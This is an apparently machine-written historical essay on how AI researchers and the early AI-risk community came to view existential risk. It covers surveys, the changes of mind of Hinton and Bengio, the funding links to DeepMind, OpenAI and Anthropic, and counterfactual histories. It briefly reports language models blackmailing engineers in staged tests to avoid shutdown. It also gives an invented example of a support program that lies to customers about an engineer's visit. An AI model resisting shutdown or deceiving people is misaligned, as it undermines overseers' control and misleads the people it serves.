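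Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell was already warning about the danger in public, but because he had answered "more than 25 years", Etzioni counted him as evidence that experts weren't worried. They wrote that the same figures could have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

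They were right about the poll, but their own evidence was weak. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Enthusiasm also affected who replied to the wider survey. About 64% of the people Bostrom and Müller contacted at a conference on AGI took part, compared with 31% overall.

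Etzioni apologised only for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that the debate needed data and that his poll had supplied some. The poll did record a correct forecast, since nobody in the sample expected superintelligence by March 2026 and it had not arrived by then. But forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive don't by themselves show whether the respondents thought the danger was real.

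### What larger surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, asked about both in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran with Dafoe and two others. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2022 and 2023.

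| Year | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The dates deserve little trust. In 2016, researchers who were asked when machines could do every human occupation put an even chance 122 years away. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a date most of a century earlier, although such machines could presumably do every job too. If researchers had held firm views about the date, the wording would not have changed their answers so much.

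The last column is more surprising because in 2016 at least half of the researchers who answered put the chance of something like human extinction at 5% or more. At the time, Ng was still joking about Mars and the AI100 panel saw no imminent threat. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and a respondent who has to divide 100% among five boxes may put 5% in one without much thought. Even so, the public quotations seem to have made the field sound more dismissive than it was.

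Some of the researchers surveyed also answered questions about an argument of Russell's. He argued that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values, so if people care about one of those others, the system may do exactly what they asked and still produce a terrible result. This is a mathematical version of Wiener's bottle factory example. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said it wasn't a real problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while about 8% thought it was more valuable.

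Going by those answers, most of the experts accepted that the problem was real, but most would still have worked on something else.

### The danger, the date or the remedy?

Russell sorts the objections he hears from technical audiences into denial (the problem can't be real), deflection (it is real, but we shouldn't work on it) and instant solutions (such as an off switch), in a passage reprinted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). All three appear in the statements from 2009 to 2016, but the most common by far is deflection on the grounds that AI is too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, told The New Yorker that it was ridiculous to talk about such things so early because AI was "eons away". Etzioni told the same magazine that much of the disagreement was about time scale. He had written a short paper on the control of machines decades earlier and had concluded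 that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

LeCun was the main exception. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argues that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which AI never needed because it didn't evolve. Etzioni also addressed the danger itself, arguing that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). His argument resembles Karnofsky's case for tools. In these passages, neither man addressed Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, even without a survival instinct.

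Researchers in these exchanges thought it was too early to solve the problem because the machines didn't exist. Hardly any of them claimed it was too hard. Hanson also thought it was too early, but he had worked out reasons for thinking that waiting would do little harm, while most researchers seem to have assumed this. Grace noticed the assumption when she asked respondents in the 2016 survey whether concerns about AI rested on misunderstandings. Of the 118 who answered, most thought they largely did. Grace (2017) read the 74 written explanations, and the most common complaint was that outsiders didn't realise how narrow current systems were and how far away general AI was. She accepted some of this, but her impression was that AI researchers often take for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, and so conclude that anyone who is worried must expect it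 soon.

Self-interest may also have played a part. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers to tobacco and oil companies, which denied the harm their products did. The comparison is too harsh for 2015, when most AI researchers had spent their careers in a field that kept disappointing its funders. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. A researcher who remembered those collapses had an honest reason to distrust anyone who announced that machines were about to take over.

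A minority of researchers agreed with the early risk community but mostly didn't advertise it. McAllester wrote on his blog that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, so it seemed prudent to think about making it friendly. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to become practically important after that. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the possibility of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, and wrote on his website that saying so was going out on a limb in proper scientific circles. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously.

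Nobody knows how large this group was. Popular Science called the worried researchers an extreme minority in 2015, which was probably accurate if it meant those willing to express worry under their own names. The anonymous answers a year later suggest that many more would have admitted to some worry anonymously.

### What changed Hinton's mind, and Bengio's

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger of AI. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that Hinton had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people.

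His reasons came from the models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton put the number for the technology behind ChatGPT at between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. On those figures, each of its connections holds at least ten thousand times as much knowledge as one of ours. The comparison favours the machine, since we also use our brains for other things, such as walking and recognising relatives, but it led Hinton to suspect that the machines had a better way of learning than brains do. When one copy of a model learns something, it can also pass it to all the others almost at once, which people can never match.

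In an interview published by Technology Times, he said this realisation had shaken his confidence that superior machine intelligence "wasn't coming for quite a while". He now expected it in five to 20 years, though he wouldn't rule out one year or a hundred. Eight years earlier he had said it would come no sooner than 2070.

Hinton's view about control hardly changed. In 2023 he said he knew of no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones, and he had told The New Yorker almost the same thing in 2015. So for at least eight years he had believed that people would probably be unable to control a superior machine, and he had kept building towards one because he thought it was a long way off. On a New Yorker podcast he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", but he had accepted a central premise of the case for AI risk long before he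 began to worry.

Bengio changed his mind in a similar way, but we know more about the arguments he had already heard. In May 2023 he published an essay on how rogue AIs may arise, meaning autonomous systems whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. According to Digital Trends, he said that current systems were nowhere near being an existential threat but that more advanced ones could be "catastrophic". That August he wrote that ChatGPT had led him to shorten his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also wrote that he had previously paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control.

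He must have had the opportunity, given the 66-reply thread. If Krueger remembers correctly, argument alone moved Bengio from calling the concern nonsense to calling it something for a few people to think about, and he stayed there for about seven years. The language models moved him the rest of the way. They might have done so without Krueger, but someone who had never heard the argument might also have looked at ChatGPT in 2022 and seen only a very good product, as many people did.

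LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, worked on the same technology and could use the same models, but he did not change his mind. His objections had never been only about timing. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reports.

### Researchers since 2023

Like Hinton, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys came to expect advanced AI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance came forward by about 13 years, but their median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more had already risen from about half in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Asked around then whether leading researchers had shifted further,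 Krueger thought that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had helped.

Prominent researchers still disagree. In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He told CBS News that year that "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here", as TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports. He countered LeCun's more optimistic view by pointing out that language models had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The models did this in staged tests, and they had learned from text written by people, who have a survival instinct. Their behaviour still counts somewhat against the argument that a machine that never evolved would have no reason to protect itself.

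Opinion still ranges from the company employees who warned of extinction in September 2026 to Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect people to keep AI under control. Krueger wrote in 2026 that concern finally seemed to be going mainstream, though he added that he had thought so before. He sees the claim that AI is all hype as the modern successor to the old objection that real AI is too far away.

### Did they reject the idea or its timing?

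This record can be read in two ways. One is that the people who knew the most about AI rejected a freely available idea, so the priority can't have been a default conclusion. The other is that they objected only to its timing and accepted it when the technology arrived, as would be expected if it were a default conclusion.

The second reading fits what most of them said. Ng, Etzioni, Feigenbaum and the AI100 panel all relied on the claim that the danger was far off, and Hinton changed his estimate of the timing much more than his view of whether AI could be controlled. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman gives a similar explanation for an earlier and smaller shift. He told colleagues that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their attitude within about five years of Asilomar, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear, rather than because anyone had persuaded them.

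But it doesn't show that the priority followed easily. Bostrom and Muehlhauser expected human-level AI later than the median researcher in Bostrom's survey did, and still thought work on the risk should start at once. The two sides could therefore agree about the date. They disagreed about whether a danger several decades away deserved serious effort at the time, and the researchers' technical knowledge gave them no special expertise on that question.

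They were also bad at judging how much time they had. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine able to describe the content of a picture was at least 20 years away. Google announced one the following month, according to The New Yorker. Selman says researchers similarly misjudged deep learning as a whole, which many in the field had given up on before it worked. Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to bring the problem about, misjudged its timing by decades. Researchers who plan to take the problem seriously once it gets close need to be able to tell when it is close.

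The default claim's prediction came true, but late and only in part. Two of the three most prominent deep learning researchers were persuaded in 2023, 14 years after the Asilomar meeting, and the third still hasn't been. Defenders of the claim can argue that 2023 was soon enough, but they will find it much harder to argue that the priority was obvious in 2009, when 25 leading experts spent months on the question and decided to reassure the public.

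## What did the early risk community bring about?

In 2009, when the Asilomar panel decided to reassure the public, the early risk community had hardly any influence on AI researchers. It had more influence on investors and on people who wanted to start AI companies. Emails, court exhibits and grant records now document a good deal of that influence, and much of it is connected to the laboratories that build today's most powerful AI. These records show who met whom, who paid, and what people said at the time, but they can't show whether the same things would have happened without the community's influence.

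### DeepMind's first investor

In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. The speakers in 2010 included Shane Legg, who had posted to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had once run a video game studio. Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI and needed money for a company.

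millicosm, in *Book Review*, retells what happened next from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. According to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a 2024 essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the conference and asked for support, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Thiel liked the idea partly because it was so unfashionable. *Book review*, a second review of Mallaby's history, reports that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn bought shares in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

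These accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent, and Altman, a rival of DeepMind, has supported them. He wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the Overton window", meaning far outside respectable opinion. He was partly teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

The link between the Summit and DeepMind's first funding is strong, but it is less clear how much the community affected what DeepMind did with the money. Legg took the danger seriously, and wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis bargained for a committee to oversee the safe use of DeepMind's AI. The committee held a tense meeting at SpaceX but no longer exists, and millicosm calls the plan a complete failure.

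### Bostrom's book, Musk and Altman

Many AI researchers disliked Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it reached wealthy people outside the field. Bill Gates supplied a quote for the cover. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* reported the tweet and described the book as one that "involves a robot uprising".

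Musk was already worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out, and the book probably gave him better arguments for that fear. At college, some 20 years earlier, he had put AI on a list of five things that would most affect humanity's future. He had also invested in DeepMind and in another company that hoped to build human-level AI. Musk testified that OpenAI began with an insult from Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines (Fortune, 2026). Musk's biographer dates that quarrel to 2013, the year before the book was published.

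The evidence about Altman is better, because he wrote down his reasons before he had an AI company to promote. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces two essays in which he calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommends Bostrom's book as the best thing he has seen on the subject, and his argument closely follows the community's, including Omohundro's point about resources and self-preservation. He calls it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then dismiss it as far off. He proposes a new government agency to monitor companies' progress and require safeguards. He thanks seven people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI.

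Three months later Altman wrote to Musk. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* collects their messages, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had concluded that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and he thought it would therefore be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

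*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) lists the later exhibits. In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". He wanted to call the laboratory Freemind to contrast with DeepMind, which he compared to the one ring that rules them all. In April 2016 he told the head of Nvidia that OpenAI aimed to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

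The founders also feared each other. In a September 2017 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worried that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

These emails are good evidence because the people who wrote them had no lawsuit in mind. Musk's testimony in 2026 is weaker evidence. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reports that he claimed "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time", and that lawyers disputed how much safety had mattered to him. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury found for Altman, but its decision was about broken promises and money, so the verdict is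 little evidence of who was sincerely afraid in 2015.

Musk and Altman had other motives too. A reader of the emails on LessWrong suggests that men like them want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have found some fault with whoever was ahead. Perhaps he would have, but both men gave AI risk as a reason in the emails at the time, and Altman's essays show where he got his version of the argument.

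### Puerto Rico and the first research grants

In January 2015, between the tweet and the first of those emails, Musk attended a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded the year before. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them, a reference to the conference's open letter. He hardly needed the letter to make up his mind, since he was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015), but it let him present the gift as support for the experts.

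The institute received almost 300 proposals. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. About $6 million came from Musk. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says the organization added the other $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and describes the competition as the first to offer grants specifically for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

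This link is the best documented, because the donors and the institute published their accounts within months. Open Philanthropy also disclosed who was friends with whom. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's grant. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy. His successor at MIRI, which had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Amodei, as a technical adviser, argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

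The money reached beyond this circle, for example to Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Its effects are harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. It also reports that Russell got language like the institute's into a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. But Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the benefits had been, and it had begun to worry that some researchers described their existing work as safety research and carried on as before. Eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism. Many of the projects also received only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate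 student.

Open Philanthropy then became the field's main funder. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who had told donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute, joined OpenAI's board.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was the sceptic on the May 2011 phone call who told Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse. Ten years later, he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested.

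The edited transcript of that call shows that Amodei heard the community's case early, from its most persuasive donor. It doesn't show that the call convinced him, and in 2011 it clearly hadn't. By 2015, he was advising Open Philanthropy on safety grants and reading Altman's drafts. Others, including Karnofsky, have since moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left to help design Claude's character.

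Anthropic is the laboratory with the closest personal ties to the early risk community, and it took money from the community's donors. DeepMind got an introduction and an early investor from the community, and OpenAI's founders got arguments and later a large grant.

### The 2023 statement and the government institutes

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Gates. Krueger, the researcher who had argued with Bengio by email in Montreal, says he initiated the statement.

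The statement came fairly directly from the early risk community, since Krueger had gone into AI research because he feared extinction, and all three companies had the histories just described. But the signatures that impressed newspapers most were Hinton's and Bengio's, and both had changed their minds mainly because of what language models could do. The community can therefore take credit for the statement and some of its signatures.

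Britain announced its AI Safety Institute that November, during a summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced one the same week. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names. The clearest link to the early risk community is Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects funded after Puerto Rico, then worked on safety at OpenAI, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. The American government therefore hired an expert from a field that the community had helped fund. His hiring doesn't show what persuaded ministers and officials to create the institutes, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

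### How large was the field?

Nobody kept count in the early years, so the figures for 2010 and 2015 below are rough estimates based on known organisations and grants. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Year | People working mainly on AI risk | Money a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 10 | about $1 million |
| 2015 | 50 to 100 | $3 million to $6 million |
| 2020 | a few hundred | about $50 million |
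| 2025 | about 1,100 | no good estimate |

The $50 million figure comes from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the careers guide that calls the problem moderately tractable. The guide also estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the problem in 2022, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. The 2025 figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who counted about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other work.

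By 2025 much of the work took place inside AI companies, where safety research is hard to separate from ordinary product development. An engineer who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice could be counted as doing either, so the total depends on which engineers you include. Even so, the field grew about a hundredfold in 15 years. It is still small compared with an industry that spends many billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable.

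### Did they speed up what they feared?

Drawing on the same histories, Torres argues in Salon that no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI than the people who warned about it. They organised the conferences, wrote the blog posts that made AGI interesting, and founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk is the clearest example. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months, and four months later he announced his own new AI company.

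henryaj, the essayist who thinks it may have been worse to be right about AI, concentrates on two technical advances. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others developed in 2017 as a way to teach a machine goals that are hard to write down. It works in stages:

1. People look at pairs of outputs from a system and say which they prefer.
2. A second program learns to give each output a score that predicts those choices. The predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a lead of 2 points means about 88%.
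3. Further training adjusts the original system to produce outputs that score highly.

Christiano and his colleagues intended reinforcement learning from human feedback for alignment, because it lets people steer a machine without stating their purpose exactly, the problem Wiener raised in 1960. It also turned language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that people will pay for.

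The other advance was the discovery of scaling laws. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training is scaled up. The error was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation cut it by about 11%. A company could now estimate the results of a very expensive training run before paying for it. henryaj cites the journalist Karen Hao's account that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single language model, while many colleagues doubted it would work and some preferred to scale up more gradually.

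The essay compares this with the conduct of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept quiet and urged his colleagues to do the same, and he pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. In henryaj's view, the people who worried about AI skipped the stage of keeping quiet, at a time when it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models.

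Much can be said in the early community's defence. Torres's list covers money, conferences and companies, but much of the technology came from people who were not worried about AI risk at the time. Hinton's group at Toronto started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of network behind all the leading language models. Some of the people Torres blames also joined late or disagreed with the early community. Amodei was a sceptic in 2011, and Altman seems to have come to believe through Bostrom that superintelligence would be dangerous, without concluding that nobody should build it.

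People who work on safety inside the laboratories also argue that staying out would have been worse, because AI would then be built by the people who fear it least. Tallinn accepts that the criticism of his investments has some merit, but he says that Anthropic would have easily raised the money elsewhere and that he spends his profits on AI safety.

The argument about who would otherwise have built AI is plausible, but anyone can use it. Altman used it in May 2015, when he told Musk that AI was coming anyway and that somebody other than Google should build it first. The result was OpenAI, which raced Google, and in 2021 some former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Each group had reasons to trust itself more than its rivals, and its work gave them a reason to hurry.

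In 2015, Musk's fear of AI led him to fund the first academic grants in AI safety and to help found OpenAI. If the early risk community deserves some credit for the grants because it helped persuade him that AI was dangerous, it also deserves some blame for any harm OpenAI does.

Causal credit can be negative if the community hastened dangerous AI more than it hastened work on controlling it. Suppose it caused serious work on control to start eight years earlier and dangerous AI to arrive three years earlier. People would then have five more years to prepare. If it brought the work forward by only two years and the danger by three, they would have one year less, and the world would probably have been safer if the community had kept quiet. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all years alike, although a year of research on a working model may teach people more about controlling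 AI than several years of theory did around 2005.

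## Would the concern have become central without that community?

To replace these invented numbers with real ones, we would have to estimate what would have happened if the early risk community had never existed. Nobody has studied this rigorously. The published attempts are a piece of alternative history on LessWrong and some reader comments there and on the EA Forum. Most of the writers seem to know the community well, which gives them information but also a stake in the answer. Their estimates are guesses, but they give reasons for them, and we can check some of those reasons against people who came to worry about AI by other routes.

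### A quieter world

The alternative history describes a world in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Deep learning still takes off, and engineers still invent the transformer to improve machine translation. But nobody thinks of these systems as a step towards general intelligence, so nobody bets on making them much bigger. In 2021 cloud companies sell the first large language models as clever mimics. They don't train one with as much computation as GPT-3.5 until 2025. In our world, GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

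In this scenario, companies then discover that larger models work better, at a time when chips are already cheap and plentiful. Two years later their models are several generations ahead, and they immediately use them in their own businesses. Hardly anyone has thought about what goals these models might have. When a phone company trains a support program to close complaints quickly, the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and the firms that sell such programs respond by adding a dashboard. People start to treat safety as urgent in 2028, after they have handed much of their infrastructure over to AI. Without the early community, powerful AI arrives a few years later but more suddenly, which leaves people less time to prepare.

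The author admits that none of this is evidence. The story also removes far more than the early risk community. In it, Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Their worry and serious interest in AGI were the most likely ways for the concern to arise without the community, and the author rules out both at the start.

The sudden ending needs a further change to history. During the pandemic, European regulators push ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to license its technology. This has no obvious connection to Yudkowsky, and one reader suspected that the story needed more than one point of divergence. In the story, models the size of GPT-4 cost several million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. A late start without the licences would explain only part of that drop. If the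 price of computation halves every two years, a company that starts three years late pays about 35% as much for the same training run.

Another commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours, at least up to 2025. Different people and companies would be leading, and progress would be perhaps six months to a year behind. The commenter's reasons are similar to those for the default claim. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, Kurzweil and Moravec were already projecting when computers would overtake people, and plenty of engineers would have wanted to beat humans at Go or build a better chatbot. Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, but other founders would have found other investors, a bit later or on slightly worse terms.

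The author replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. Solar power languished for a couple of decades after its first wave of enthusiasm, although the technology was available. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the AI field, they might not have concentrated on language models.

The technology would probably have been delayed by more than six months but less than three years. Six months seems too short because even inside OpenAI, many people doubted that one enormous language model was worth the money. But Google had invented the transformer and could afford to scale it up, so the delay probably wouldn't have reached three years.

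Their disagreement is mostly about how fast AI would have advanced. The commenter, who gave the most confident published estimate that little would have changed without the early community, still expected less attention to the possibility of doom and less work on alignment.

### One person or everybody?

Another LessWrong comment considers a world in which only Yudkowsky is missing. Its writer expects that the situation around AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different", though probably substantially worse overall. Bostrom was already discussing the subject with Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The writer thinks Shulman would still have met Karnofsky and talked to him about AI, but that Christiano and the first effective altruists would have come across the ideas more slowly. The writer has a low opinion of Yudkowsky's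 reasoning about AI, and guesses that the field's ideas might even be better without him.

Nearly everyone on this list of replacements belonged to the early risk community or would have reached the subject through it. A twin-engine airliner can fly on either engine, but it still needs one of them. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Bostrom might each have been replaceable because the other was there, but the world would have been very different if neither had been there.

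One reader questioned even the modest claim about effective altruists. LessWrong was one of three groups that first formed the movement, and the reader thought this was largely why the movement took up AI. With other founders, it could have become something quite different. Its interest in AI matters because Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the same movement, became the field's main source of money. Karnofsky's eight years of doubt support the reader's point. People around him kept making the case for AI risk, and a movement that talked only about malaria and factory farming would have given him fewer occasions to reconsider.

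Others think the early community had more effect on how well people thought about AI risk than on when they began to worry. One commenter imagined a world where AI safety still catches on, but the people it attracts are too panicked to think carefully and repeat whatever spreads easily. Someone replied that members of most subcultures think they are unusually virtuous in this way, and should discount the feeling. By contrast, one reader suggested that the subject might have looked less like a fringe interest without Yudkowsky's more extreme scenarios.

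It is hard to know how many people would have found the problem on their own, because almost anyone likely to do so had probably already read Yudkowsky or someone influenced by him. Judging whether someone came to the concern independently therefore requires knowing when they began to worry and whom they had read or met by then.

### Stuart Russell waited 18 years

Stuart Russell is the best candidate for someone who would have raised the alarm without that community. Soon after arriving at Berkeley, he read David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar unsettles a panel of famous literary theorists by asking what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* thinking that someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" They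 wrote that the outcome might be good or bad and reached no firm conclusion. The Singularity Institute opened five years later, so Russell did not get the question from the early risk community.

For a long time Russell did little with the idea. In the late 1990s he held a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that few of his colleagues cared about the long-term effects of their work, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). By 2010, he writes, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he had become convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. TIME dates his preoccupation with it to about the same year.

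In the meantime, Russell had read the outsiders' work. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Norvig has three and a half pages on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. The discussion covers Yudkowsky's proposals for designing a friendly AI and Omohundro's suggestion that even an innocent chess program could endanger society. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints part of it.

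Russell had contact with members of the early community when he went public. In August 2013 he chaired a panel on the future of AI at the field's big international conference in Beijing, where Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute was one of the speakers. By February 2014 Russell was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and was using Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports that he found many arguments for the danger unconvincing but considered Omohundro's more substantial. In January 2015 he drafted the open letter on keeping AI beneficial and was the first to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

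Faster progress in AI also influenced Russell. He told GiveWell that the case for putting off the subject had weakened over the previous five or ten years because many areas of AI had sped up. They would have sped up as much, or nearly as much, without the early community, and Russell could have taken the rest of the argument from Wiener and Good. His colleagues might have listened, too. The Beijing panel took place on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed talks, and the speakers expected people to go sightseeing, but Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembers a full hall.

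The early community may even have made Russell's job harder. He told GiveWell that some researchers still didn't take the subject seriously, and that for years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that mostly lacked technical credentials.

So he would probably have spoken up eventually, but his history counts against the view that the priority follows easily from the idea. He was as well placed as anybody to see the problem, and he put it in his own textbook, but he then took 18 years to decide it was urgent.

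### Bill Joy worried early and chose something else

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy, a founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, dates his unease to an evening in the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had always regarded conscious robots as science fiction, but now somebody he respected was calling them a near-term possibility.

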